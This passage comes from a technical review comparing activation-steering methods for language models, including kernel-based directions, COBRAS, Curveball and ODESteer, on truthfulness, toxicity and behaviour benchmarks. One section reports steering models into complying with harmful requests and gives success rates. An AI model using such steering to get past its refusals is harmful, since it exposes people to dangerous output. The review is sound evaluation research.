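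The limit also concerns the estimated densities, and Dalili and colleagues don't prove that these densities or their gradients converge to the true ones. For them to converge, the bandwidth has to shrink as the number of examples grows, which reintroduces the curse of dimensionality. Gretton and colleagues cite a standard result that, with the best bandwidth, the error of a kernel density estimate from n examples in d dimensions falls as n^(−4/(4+d)). In 4,096 dimensions, halving the error would take more than 10³⁰⁰ times as many examples.

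Kernelized Activation Steering avoids this problem by estimating a simpler quantity. With a fixed bandwidth, its score at any point is a difference between averages of numbers from 0 to 1, so the sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, whatever the dimension. Gretton and colleagues similarly argue that comparing two samples doesn't require estimating their densities first.

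### Curveball

Raval and colleagues use a kernel to change coordinates. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which data vary most. Kernel principal component analysis does the same in a kernel's feature space, so its coordinates can follow curved structure in the original space. Curveball uses the polynomial kernel (x·y + γ)^p with p = 2 or 3.

Curveball maps the training activations to these coordinates and takes the unit vector pointing from the mean of the negative examples to the mean of the positive ones. To steer an activation, it maps the activation to the same coordinates, adds the unit vector multiplied by a chosen strength, and maps the result back. The inverse mapping is only approximate, and the few coordinates omit much of the activation. Curveball therefore also maps the unsteered coordinates back, subtracts the result from the original activation, and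 adds this residual to the steered activation, so a strength of zero leaves the activation unchanged.

Curveball uses the same direction for every activation in the new coordinates. That direction varies in the original space only because the mapping is curved. The direction is another form of the mean difference and does not estimate a log-density ratio.

Raval and colleagues prefer a polynomial kernel to a Gaussian one because it captures the overall shape of the data and has few parameters, which should help it generalize. They tested Curveball on artificial data, with two classes on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. It ended nearer to the center of the positive class than steering with the mean difference did in 72.9% of the combinations of curvature and strength, mainly where the curvature was high. Step size may explain part of this advantage, because higher curvature meant a smaller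 sphere while the range of strengths stayed the same, so the linear steps overshot by more.

### How wide should the kernel be?

Bandwidth decides how adaptive a kernel method is. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. Smoothing them with a Gaussian kernel adds σ² to the variance in every direction, so the gradient of the smoothed log ratio is

(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹Δμ

This is the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested, with σ² in place of λ. As the kernel widens, the direction moves from the probe's direction toward the mean difference, Δμ. In the example with two correlated numbers, the angle to Δμ falls from 39 degrees without smoothing to 22 degrees at σ = 1 and 5 degrees at σ = 3.

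By default, Abdullaev and colleagues set σ to the median distance between stored activations. The average squared distance between two members of a class is twice the class's variance summed over all dimensions. If the squared median is close to this average, σ² is at least twice the variance in any single direction. The smoothed ratio's gradient is then at most about 12 degrees from Δμ, whatever the covariance.

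Weighting the two classes by their densities adds further variation to the witness function's direction, but this is also small at the default bandwidth. For Gaussian classes with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1 and means 2 apart, the direction at a typical negative activation is about half a degree from Δμ, compared with about 6 degrees for 20 coordinates. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so they may be closer to the 20-coordinate case. The default bandwidth thus removes most of the wrong-way steps in the one-number example, but also most of the direction's adaptation to each activation.

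Much narrower kernels have the opposite problem, because a handful of neighbours determine the direction. If σ is a tenth of the typical distance, an example 5% closer than another counts more than 100 times as much.

Abdullaev and colleagues ran their main test on multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as corrigibility and sycophancy, using 50 questions per behaviour to choose the layer, strength and kernel settings. In both models, the tuned Gaussian kernel did somewhat better on average than the mean difference. They also tried kernels based on the angle between activations or on the sum of absolute differences between coordinates. The best kernel on those 50 questions varied between behaviours and models.

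COBRAS uses an even wider kernel. At each step, it sets b for each class to the largest squared distance from the activation to any example of that class, so every kernel value is between 0.61 and 1. Each weight depends on one kernel value directly and on others through the inner sum, so moving the activation can change an unnormalized weight by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. Setting b this way also departs from Proposition 1, which assumes one fixed bandwidth for both classes.

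If all the weights within a class were equal and all the examples about equally far away, the field would point along the part of Δμ tangent to the sphere, which is the direction Spherical Steering uses. When Dalili and colleagues tested equal weights in Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 63.6% to 62.9%, which is within the variation between runs. The fitted bridge therefore contributes little to the direction in this model. Relying on the nearest examples makes steering worse. In a separate test, using only the 64 nearest examples of each class lowered the share from 67.5% to 61.6%, while keeping a random quarter of the examples lowered it only to 66.5%.

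### Storage and computing cost

All three methods need the training activations, or a substitute for them, while the model runs, whereas ODESteer needs only its 8,000 weights and the random assignments of its sketch.

| Method | What it stores | Main setting of the kernel | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernelized Activation Steering | all examples, or 64 landmarks | bandwidth: median distance, or tuned | 1.5%, one step |
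| COBRAS | all examples, their potentials and pair weights | bandwidth: largest squared distance, recomputed at each step | 32%, ten steps |
| Curveball | examples and the fitted components | polynomial degree, 2 or 3 | none reported |

The slowdowns are not directly comparable. Abdullaev and colleagues timed one step on 50 multiple-choice questions, where the mean difference added 0.35%. Dalili and colleagues timed generating 50 tokens for each of 100 prompts, with 1,311 positive and 1,672 negative examples. Keeping a quarter of the examples and taking two steps instead of ten cut the slowdown to 7%, but lowered the share of truthful and informative answers by 1.8 percentage points. Almost all of the speedup came from taking fewer steps.

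To reduce the number of comparisons in their method, Abdullaev and colleagues tried the Nyström approximation, which expresses the kernel through a small random subset of examples called landmarks. All the examples still influence the coefficients, but steering needs only the distances to the landmarks. With 64 landmarks and a system prompt that discouraged each behaviour, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 43% to 52%, while that of the short-sighted, reward-seeking answer fell from 58% to 55%. Neither version had much effect on two of the six behaviours. The approximation therefore seems usable for these tests, although it changes the steering as well as reducing the computation.

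Curveball needs more data than the other two methods. Existing datasets had only 200 to 300 examples per behaviour, so Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each behaviour. They expect the mapping and its inverse to slow down generation.

COBRAS becomes impractical for very large datasets because it needs a cost for every pair of examples. Fitting takes 13 milliseconds for the truthfulness data and 9.6 seconds for 60,000 examples per class. At 100,000 per class, the cost table alone takes up 37.3 GiB, and fitting requires more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has.

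## Does a higher log-density ratio mean a more typical positive activation?

An activation with a high log-density ratio is more common among positive examples than among negative ones, but it can be extremely rare in both classes. Following the gradient of h can therefore move an activation far from every training example.

### A ratio without a limit

Suppose positive activations follow N(1, 1) and negative ones follow N(−1, 1). The log-density ratio is then h(a) = 2a, which has no maximum. It is 2 at a = 1, the center of the positive class, and 10 at a = 5. At a = 5, the positive density is only 0.0003 of its peak, but it is about 22,000 times the negative density because the negative density has fallen even further.

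Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which steering has the same effect on words. Adding α times the mean difference multiplies the weight of each possible next word by a ratio raised to the power α. The ratio is the word's typical probability after positive contexts divided by its typical probability after negative ones.

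Suppose a common word has probability 0.2 after positive contexts and 0.1 after negative ones, and a rare word has probabilities 0.01 and 0.0001. Their positive-to-negative ratios are 2 and 100. If we steer a negative context with α = 1, the common word is 20 times as likely as the rare one, just as in positive text. With α = 2, the rare word is 2.5 times as likely as the common one. Strong steering thus favours words that are distinctive of positive text over words that are common in it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probability of most target words rises, peaks and then falls as α grows, and their experiments with eleven language models supported the theory.

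### Ratio, density and transport

One could raise the positive density p+ alone instead of the ratio. In the example above, the gradient of log p+ is 1 − a, so every activation moves to 1 and stops there. This prevents the runaway, but real positive activations are spread out. In many dimensions, the point of highest density isn't even typical. If activations had 4,096 independent Gaussian components, each with variance 1, the density would be highest at the mean, but nearly all activations would lie about 64 units away from it.

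A third objective, transport, is to move the negative activations so that, as a group, they are distributed like the positive ones. If the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, adding Δμ to every negative activation does this exactly, and with the least total squared movement. Transport therefore determines both the direction and the strength of the shift, whereas increasing h sets no limit on the strength. The mean difference also suits this objective better than the probe's weights, because a shift along θ can't move the negative mean to the positive mean unless θ is parallel to Δμ.

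The three objectives differ more when the classes have different widths. In the earlier example, where the positives are centered at 2 and the negatives are centered at 0 but twice as wide, the transport map sends an activation a to 2 + a/2.

| Starting activation | End point, raising the ratio | End point, raising p+ | End point, transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 2 | 2 |
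| 4 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |

Transport does not move the activation at 4, because that point is equally far out in both classes relative to each class's width.

Some steering methods are designed directly for these other objectives. *LinEAS* (2025) learns maps for all layers together so that steered activations match the target ones in distribution. *UniSteer* (2026) models the distribution of activations that go with a written description, which is closer to aiming at p+. COBRAS also fits a transport plan, but uses it to weight the examples in its steering field and to check whether a prompt is familiar enough to steer, rather than to move activations to the plan's end points.

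### The missing density term

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have a standard way to combine a classifier with a density. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, explain this method, called classifier guidance, with an identity that we can write for activations as

∇log p+(a) = ∇log p(a) + ∇log p(positive | a)

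Here p(a) is the density of all the data. Its gradient keeps the sample plausible, while the classifier's gradient moves it toward the target class. For a linear probe, the classifier's term is (1 − r)θ, where r is the probe's probability for that class, so the term shrinks toward zero as r approaches 1.

In the example with h = 2a and equal class sizes, the classifier's term at a = −1 is 1.76 and the density term is 0.24, so both increase a. At a = 5 the classifier's term is only 0.0001 and the density term is −4, so together they move the activation back toward the data. Users of diffusion models often multiply the classifier's term by a factor above 1 to make images more convincing, though less varied. Even with a factor of 10, the resulting density in this example peaks at about a = 1.6. Steering along ∇h has no density term, so it keeps increasing a even when the activation is already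 far from the data.

Discriminator guidance is even closer to steering, because it uses a log-density ratio. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*, describe how a classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones can correct the generator. In terms of activations, the identity behind it is

∇log p+(a) = ∇log p−(a) + ∇h(a)

The gradient of h is thus a correction to the gradient of another density, and steering methods apply only the correction. Diffusion models also add noise during sampling, which keeps samples from collapsing onto the peak. Their classifier is trained at every noise level, whereas a steering probe is usually trained only on unsteered activations.

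*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds something like the missing term. They trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from ordinary web text. They mix each steered activation with noise in equal parts, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps, which returns the activation to a more typical region. In tests of sentiment, personality traits and individual features of the model, this made the text more fluent at the same strength of the wanted concept. The correction comes after steering and uses the density of activations from ordinary web text instead of p+, so it isn't classifier guidance. But it is good evidence that part of the damage from steering comes from unnatural activations and not from the concept itself.

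### How much does an unnatural activation matter?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a random steering vector, the steered activation almost surely equals no activation that any prompt produces. Because there are only countably many prompts, this is true of even a tiny random push, so how far the activation lands from natural ones matters more in judging whether it is typical.

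*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares steering paths on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line moved the model's outputs far from its normal ones, while following a surface fitted to natural activations kept them close. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes the same idea as an assumption in its model of lost capability.

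Later layers may undo small changes to an activation. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes natural activations as lying in separate basins, with successive layers pulling disturbed activations back. On this account, a push changes the model's behaviour only if it is large enough to reach another basin.

A natural activation also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that switch a model to a different task. Replacing the activation at one layer with the one the model produces for that task had almost no effect. The steering vector also had almost no effect when scaled to match the natural difference in activations, but a much larger vector changed the answer. This is probably because the rest of the network still carried the original task. Maximizing p+ at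 a single layer may therefore move the activation too little to change the behaviour, even if maximizing h moves it too far.

### Gradients away from the training examples

The estimated ratio can also be unreliable in these regions. The log loss depends only on the scores at the training examples, so two classifiers that give the same scores there fit equally well. Their scores elsewhere depend on the function class and the regularization penalty.

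Suppose the true ratio is again 2a, but a quadratic classifier learns 2a + 0.2a². This error raises the average log loss by only about 0.003. Near the data, the learned slope is close to the true slope of 2, at 1.6 for a = −1 and 2.4 for a = 1. But it is negative to the left of −5, so steering along the gradient would move an unfamiliar activation at −6 away from both classes. A linear probe's gradient is the same everywhere, so it can't learn a false reversal like this one, but it also misses a real reversal, as in the example with unequal widths.

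Even among the training data, a model that fits well can still have an inaccurate gradient. Sahu and colleagues added ever smaller and faster ripples to the true class probabilities in a 50-dimensional problem. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities fell from 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34.

They also proved that this can't happen if the classifier meets the same smoothness conditions as the true probabilities. A divergence of ε² then limits the squared gradient error to roughly d·ε, where d is the number of dimensions. This supports choosing smooth classifiers for steering. But the bound is weak in 4,096 dimensions, and it limits only the average error over positive samples, so it guarantees little for an activation that has moved beyond them.

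Verine and colleagues showed that ordinary overfitting causes such ripples. When the classes overlap, positive and negative examples lie close together, and a classifier that fits them all confidently has to change its score sharply between them. In their one-dimensional analysis, the gradient error grows in proportion to the number of examples. When the classes barely overlap, the gradient stays stable.

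Tests of probes on unfamiliar text give mixed evidence about flexibility:

- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained truth probes on textbook-style medical text. A small neural network gained only 0.037 in average AUROC over logistic regression, and the mean difference beat logistic regression by 0.070 on the most distant style.
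- *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found a neural network and logistic regression within 0.002 of each other on paired examples, and suggests that complex probes often overfit noise specific to a domain.
- *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found little difference in robustness between most architectures, except that linear probes could be substantially less robust, depending on how they were trained.

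The three comparisons therefore don't clearly show that flexible probes are worse at detection on new text. They measure scores, though, and steering uses gradients. A more direct test would train the same flexible classifier separately on each half of the data and compare the gradients at activations that have already been steered.

### The support gate

The log-density ratio doesn't measure how familiar an activation is, because it stays the same when both densities fall by the same factor. The sum of the two log densities does fall in that case, and COBRAS uses a similar quantity to decide whether to steer at all.

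Dalili and colleagues compute two kernel sums at the last token of the prompt, one over the negative examples and one over the positive ones, weighted by the fitted potentials φⱼ and ψᵢ. The support score is

u(a) = −log [ Σⱼ φⱼ K(a, xⱼ⁻) · Σᵢ ψᵢ K(a, xᵢ⁺) ]

A high u means little support. The bandwidth here is much narrower than in the steering field. As the bandwidth shrinks to zero, u depends only on the squared distances to the nearest negative and nearest positive examples.

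To calibrate the score, they compute u for a reference set of TruthfulQA prompts and find the fraction r of them with a lower score than the new prompt. The gate multiplies the steering strength by

g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − c))

With the coverage c set to 0.7, a prompt at the 70th percentile gets full steering, one at the 85th gets half, and one beyond every reference prompt gets none. The gate keeps the same value for the whole response.

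This rule also weakens steering on familiar prompts. If new TruthfulQA prompts have the same distribution of scores as the reference set, the gate averages 85%, and the measured average was 85.1% in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the average was 7.3% in Llama and zero in Mistral. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, it was almost zero in both.

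The format of the prompts makes this separation easier. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts contained five worked examples, while the TruthfulQA prompts contained none. On two sets of factual questions that reused the TruthfulQA instruction, the gate in Llama averaged 50% and 31%. The gate might therefore let through a mathematics problem written in the TruthfulQA format.

### A simpler gate for any method

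Dalili and colleagues also built a gate that needs no fitted potentials. It measures the distance ρ from the prompt's activation to its 32nd-nearest negative example and multiplies the steering move by

g = 1 / (1 + (ρ/ρ₀)²⁰⁰)

The radius ρ₀ is the 98th percentile of the same distance among the negative examples. The large exponent makes the gate drop sharply around this radius, from 0.88 when ρ is 1% below it to 0.12 when ρ is 1% above it.

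They fitted four steering methods on TruthfulQA in Llama 3.1 8B and tested each with and without this gate. The table gives percentages without the gate, then with it.

| Method | TruthfulQA, true and informative | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 61.0 → 58.6 | 15.8 → 48.9 | 59.8 → 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 → 58.2 | 20.4 → 49.5 | 60.4 → 61.6 |
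| Spherical Steering | 63.5 → 61.7 | 1.0 → 47.3 | 45.5 → 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 → 63.6 | 1.3 → 47.7 | 48.5 → 61.6 |

Steering for truthfulness without the gate badly hurt mathematics performance in every case. The gate kept accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU close to the unsteered level but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

COBRAS's gate is sensitive to the percentile used to set its radius. In Llama, raising the percentile from 98 to 99.5 improved the TruthfulQA score from 65.5 to 69.2% but cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5 to 11.6%. In Mistral, the default percentile blocked most of the useful steering and left the TruthfulQA score at 42.7%, compared with 59.5% at the higher setting. One reason is that the radius comes from activations at the end of answers, while the gate tests activations at the end of prompts. Results change more gradually with the support gate, which is calibrated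 on prompts. Raising its coverage from 0.6 to 0.9 in Llama lowered GSM8K accuracy only from 49.7 to 43.6%.

### Wrong direction or wrong place?

Contrastive activation addition uses one fixed vector. Adding the gate, which doesn't change the vector's direction, recovered all 33 points that steering had lost on GSM8K and kept 87% of the gain on TruthfulQA. The loss on GSM8K therefore came from applying the vector to prompts where steering was unnecessary, and it could be avoided without an adaptive direction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) makes a related criticism of methods that treat every input as if it came from the unwanted class.

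An adaptive direction wasn't enough either. COBRAS without the gate left GSM8K accuracy at 1.3%, compared with 15.8% for the fixed vector. The methods also moved the activations by different amounts, so this comparison doesn't fairly rank the directions.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm a better direction would have prevented. The model is unsteered when the gate is closed, so a closed gate would prevent harm even from a random vector. Separating the effect of the direction from the effect of the gate would require steering the same GSM8K prompts in different directions, with equal step lengths and no gate.

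The gate also can't prevent harm on prompts where steering is wanted. In Llama, ungated COBRAS lowered the share of informative answers on TruthfulQA from 97.6% to 84.9%. Both gates use only the activation before steering begins, so a familiar prompt gets full steering even if that moves its activation far from every example. Recomputing the support score after the last step would detect this.

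## Do adaptive directions steer better than fixed ones?

Adaptive methods have beaten fixed directions in most published comparisons, but much of their lead disappears when researchers tune the fixed direction well. On TruthfulQA with Mistral-7B, ODESteer beat the mean-difference direction by 14 points in the original paper and by 2 points in a later rerun. Adaptive methods also differ from fixed ones in other ways, such as how far they move each activation, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that adapting the direction helped.

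### What the tests measure

Zhao et al. and Dalili et al. tested steering on three tasks. In the truthfulness task, the model answers the 817 TruthfulQA questions, and two fine-tuned language models judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. Informativeness is judged because a model could avoid every falsehood by declining to answer. When asked where on Earth the sun never shines, for example, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B named the North Pole, but with COBRAS it answered "Nowhere".

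For helpfulness, a reward model scores steered and unsteered responses to 500 prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the steered response scores higher, with ties counting as half. For toxicity, the model continues 500 toxic prompts, and an automatic service scores the continuations from 0 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues' main score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, while Dalili and colleagues count the answers that are both. In the rerun, 41.7% of unsteered Mistral-7B's answers were truthful and 94.8% were informative. The product is 39.5%, but only 36.9% of the answers were both. Switching formulas usually changes a score by one to three points.

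### ODESteer's ablation

ODESteer follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier in ten steps. Zhao and colleagues compared it with steering along a linear probe's weights and with a version of ODESteer that takes a single step of the same total length. The table gives each method's truthfulness scores.

| Model | Probe weights | ODESteer, one step | ODESteer, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.4 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
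| Falcon-7B | 34.7 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 |

The one-step version achieves 81 to 88% of the improvement over the probe, so most of the gain comes from the nonlinear features rather than from recomputing the direction at each step. The results for toxicity are similar. For helpfulness, ten steps added 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points to the win rate. However, a win rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, or about 1.3 when averaged over three runs.

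In this ablation, all three methods steer the same layer and the same tokens. Their directions have length one, so a given strength T means the same distance for each method. Zhao and colleagues tried several values of T for the probe, but they took those values from ODESteer's own narrow range, and the probe's weights may need a larger T.

The ablation doesn't separate the effect of an adaptive direction from that of a better average direction. Nonlinear features allow the gradient to vary between activations, but they also change its average direction. With ODESteer's kernel, the activation being steered changes each training example's influence by at most 10%, so the direction may vary little in practice.

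Scaling the activations could explain part of the change in the average direction. ODESteer scales each activation to length one, so its 4,096 numbers have an average variance of at most 0.00024, and the kernel reduces this to 0.00005 for the linear terms. Sadeghi and Becker measured about 0.01 for unscaled activations in an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The same ridge penalty would therefore be at least 200 times as strong for ODESteer's linear terms as for a probe fitted to unscaled activations. A strong penalty turns the weights toward the mean difference, which usually steers better. Fitting a linear classifier to the scaled activations, with the same penalty, would show how much of the gain comes from the scaling.

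### Tuning the mean difference

Dalili and colleagues built on ODESteer's code and reran the comparison. Each cell below gives the original truthfulness score, then the rerun score.

| Method | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.0 / 29.1 | 39.3 / 36.9 | 45.0 / 43.0 | 65.9 / 64.8 |
| Probe weights | 34.7 / 32.8 | 46.4 / 47.3 | 54.4 / 53.6 | 65.8 / 65.0 |
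| Mean difference | 35.0 / 37.9 | 45.9 / 63.2 | 51.7 / 61.0 | 67.9 / 67.7 |
| ODESteer | 42.2 / 32.1 | 59.9 / 65.2 | 63.2 / 62.5 | 70.7 / 69.2 |

The mean difference gained 17 points in Mistral and 9 in Llama, and the two appendices suggest that differences in tuning may explain the gains. Zhao and colleagues tuned the strength only for the probe's weights and for a method based on principal components. They generally kept the original papers' settings for the other baselines. For the mean difference, this apparently meant adding the vector once at its natural length. Dalili and colleagues tried ODESteer's range of strengths and T = 1 for every baseline with a comparable setting, including the mean difference, and reported the best result.

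The probe's scores support this explanation. Both papers tuned the probe's strength, and its scores differ between the papers by less than two points in every model. If different questions or judges had caused the mean difference's improvement, the probe should have improved too. The scoring formula can't explain the improvement either, because under Zhao and colleagues' formula the rerun's mean difference would score even higher in Mistral, at 65.9.

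With the strength tuned, ODESteer scores 2.0 points higher than the mean difference in Mistral and 1.5 points higher in both Llama and Qwen. Two points are about 16 of the 817 questions, and the standard deviations between runs were 1.0 to 2.6 points. These differences are too small to show that ODESteer produces more truthful answers.

The ablation also has another possible explanation, because in the rerun a better fixed vector produced gains about as large as those that Zhao and colleagues attributed to adaptation. Replacing the probe's weights with the mean difference, which is also fixed, raised the score by 15.9 points in Mistral, 7.4 in Llama and 5.1 in Falcon. In the original ablation, replacing them with one-step ODESteer raised it by 11.7, 7.7 and 6.1 points.

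The mean difference beat ODESteer only on Falcon, by 37.9 to 32.1. This result is much less convincing because the rerun didn't reproduce ODESteer's original score of 42.2, even with the same range of strengths. ODESteer's win rate for helpfulness also fell, from 56.3% to 49.7%. The implementation or settings probably differed.

ODESteer compares better with the mean difference on other tasks. In the rerun, its win rate for helpfulness in Llama was 56.3%, compared with 50.9% for the mean difference. It also reduced toxicity more than the mean difference did in Llama and Mistral, but less in Falcon and Qwen.

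The toxicity results also show the danger of choosing the strength by a single score. Steering with the mean difference cut toxicity in Falcon from 0.255 to 0.076, the lowest of any method, but raised perplexity from 15 to 76. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language model. Dalili and colleagues tried T = 1 and T = 20 to 23 in Falcon, but nothing in between. An intermediate strength might have kept much of the improvement with less damage to the text.

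Adaptive directions don't always steer better than fixed ones. In the original tests, RE-Control, which follows the gradient of predicted reward, scored below even the untuned mean difference on truthfulness in all four models. TruthFlow, which uses a neural network to generate a separate vector for each activation, scored 51.8 in Llama, compared with 51.7 for the mean difference, and nearly halved generation speed.

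### Direction or strength in COBRAS?

COBRAS computes its direction from stored examples, weighted by a fitted transport plan. It scored highest on truthfulness in the rerun, with 40.3 in Falcon, 66.4 in Mistral, 68.1 in Llama and 69.7 in Qwen. It beat the tuned mean difference by 7.1 points in Llama and by 2.0 to 3.2 points in the other models. It also had the highest win rate for helpfulness in every model, including 59.7% in Llama and 57.1% in Mistral.

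In Mistral, COBRAS raised the share of truthful answers from 41.7% to 85.2% but lowered the share of informative ones from 94.8% to 80.3%. With the mean difference, 74.7% of answers were truthful and 88.2% were informative. COBRAS also slowed the model by 32%, more than ODESteer did.

COBRAS may also have benefited from finer tuning. Dalili and colleagues tested it at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 in each model, and the strength that worked best on TruthfulQA differed between models. They tested the baselines only over the ranges that Zhao and colleagues had used, plus T = 1.

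Ablations in Llama suggest that choosing the strength for each activation matters more than choosing the direction. Without the factor s, which weakens steering for activations already aligned with the mean difference, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 63.6% to 34.3%. Part of the fall came from longer steps. When Dalili and colleagues reduced the overall strength until the average step length matched the original, the share rose only to 50.4%.

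Varying the strength therefore added about 13 points at the same average step length, whereas the fitted weights on the examples added only 0.7. A version using straight-line distances instead of spherical geometry scored 61.5%, so the geometry also had a modest effect.

The benefit of variable strength didn't appear in every model. In another test, Dalili and colleagues set s to one half for every activation. The score fell from 67.1 to 60.5 in Llama and from 65.7 to 59.5 in Mistral, but rose from 68.4 to 71.2 in Qwen. They kept T unchanged, so the average strength also changed. In Llama, truthfulness fell and informativeness rose, as usually happens with weaker steering. A higher T might have recovered part of the loss.

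Some evidence suggests that COBRAS gains from recomputing its direction. In Llama, ten steps scored 68.5, compared with 64.6 for a single step of the same total length. If the field always pointed along the sphere toward one fixed target, both should end at nearly the same place, so the difference suggests that the path bends. But truthfulness hardly changed, while informativeness rose from 77.2% to 81.8%. A bent path ends nearer its starting point than a straight one of the same length, so part of the gain could come from weaker steering. In Mistral, ten steps added only 0.4 points.

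Comparing COBRAS with a fixed vector that has the same strength factor would better separate the effect of direction from the effect of strength. Spherical Steering is close to that baseline because it rotates activations toward the mean difference by an amount that depends on their alignment with it. It scored 63.5 in Llama and 60.8 in Mistral, but its strength rule differs from COBRAS's, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to the direction alone.

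### Kernel directions with a tuned baseline

Abdullaev and colleagues tuned the mean difference more thoroughly. They tested six behaviours with two-choice questions, using a system prompt that discouraged each behaviour. They measured the average probability the model gave to the answer showing that behaviour. For each behaviour, they tuned both methods on 50 validation questions, searching all the model's layers, then tested them on another 50.

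Both methods move an activation the same distance when the layer and strength setting are the same. Abdullaev and colleagues checked for side effects by averaging scores on shortened versions of five general benchmarks.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B, behaviours | Gemma 2 9B, general ability | Mistral-7B, behaviours | Mistral-7B, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 21.8 | 71.7 | 31.7 | 69.7 |
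| Mean difference | 80.5 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.5 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 62.6 |
| Kernel chosen on validation questions | 83.9 | 56.5 | 81.3 | 62.3 |
| CHaRS | 84.4 | 59.7 | 65.8 | 58.2 |

In Mistral, the chosen kernel beat the mean difference by 15 points, did better on all six behaviours and preserved more general ability. The largest gain was for preferring short-term rewards, where the probability was 44% with the mean difference and 84% with the kernel. This is the strongest result for an adaptive method against a well-tuned mean difference.

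In Gemma, the kernel method beat the mean difference by only 3.4 points, and corrigibility alone accounts for about two thirds of that gap. On three of the six behaviours, the two methods were within half a point of each other. With 50 questions per behaviour, the standard error of a six-behaviour average can be as large as 2.3 points, so a 3.4-point gap could be due to chance. The kernel method also reduced general ability by 2.5 points more than the mean difference did.

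Every method reduced general ability, by 7 to 15 points. CHaRS, which adapts its steering to clusters of examples, did slightly better than the kernel method in Gemma but no better than the mean difference in Mistral. Whether adaptation helped depended on the model and the method.

Even the Mistral result doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Abdullaev and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each method, so the best kernel may have acted at a different layer. That kernel, which averaged 81.1%, was the best single kernel in Mistral and compares activations by their angle. Its gradient has no component along the activation, so steering along it preserves the activation's length to a first approximation, while adding the mean difference can change it. If the kernel is wide, steering with it is also close to rotating the activation toward a fixed target. Comparing it with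 a method that rotates activations toward the mean difference would show whether the gain comes from rotation or from adaptation.

Choosing the layer had a much larger effect than choosing the method. In an earlier test on Gemma with the same kind of system prompt, Abdullaev and colleagues considered only two layers, and the mean difference averaged 44% over the six behaviours and the Gaussian kernel 49%. With all layers available, the mean difference reached 80.5%. For survival instinct, steering had almost no effect at either of the two layers, but with the wider search the mean difference raised the probability from 44% to 73%. A benchmark that fixes a poor layer could easily make a good direction look useless.

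### Refusals at a limited side effect

Abdullaev and colleagues also tested how often steering made models comply with harmful requests. They chose the steering strength that worked best on validation prompts without raising perplexity on ordinary instructions by more than 5%. They applied the kernel method and the mean difference at the same layer. This is a better test of direction than most because it matches the layer and limits a side effect.

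On 100 new requests in Qwen2.5-7B, the Gaussian kernel succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 91% for the mean difference. In Gemma 2 9B the rates were 86% and 76%, and in Llama 3.1 8B both were 94%. CHaRS was within 1.4 points of the mean difference in all three models. These results mildly favour the kernel method, but the largest gap is ten requests, and the limit on perplexity doesn't guarantee that the two methods had equal side effects.

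Curveball succeeded on at most 2% of requests. In Qwen and Gemma, it reached high success rates on the validation prompts only at strengths that pushed perplexity over the limit. Abdullaev and colleagues point out that it had only 256 examples here, compared with 1,500 to 2,000 in its original tests, so this result is weak evidence of how well it works with enough data.

The landmark approximation did badly on this task, although it had seemed usable for two-choice questions. With 64 landmarks, the kernel method's success rate fell to 22% in Qwen, 55% in Gemma and 3% in Llama.

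### K-Steering against averaged vectors

K-Steering follows the gradient of a neural network that recognises several styles. Oozeer and colleagues compared it with mean-difference vectors on conversational tones and debating styles. For each method and combination of styles, they used binary search to find the largest strength at which a judge model still rated the text coherent. They then chose the layer where steering most increased the target styles, according to a separate classifier applied to the model's final layer.

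The main results come from the same kind of classifier. With one target style, K-Steering raised that style's probability by 0.17 to 0.56 across models and datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.43 for the mean difference. K-Steering did better in all five comparisons with one target and in four of five with two. The exception was Mistral, where the mean difference scored 0.12 and K-Steering 0.09. Oozeer and colleagues nevertheless describe K-Steering as better in every model.

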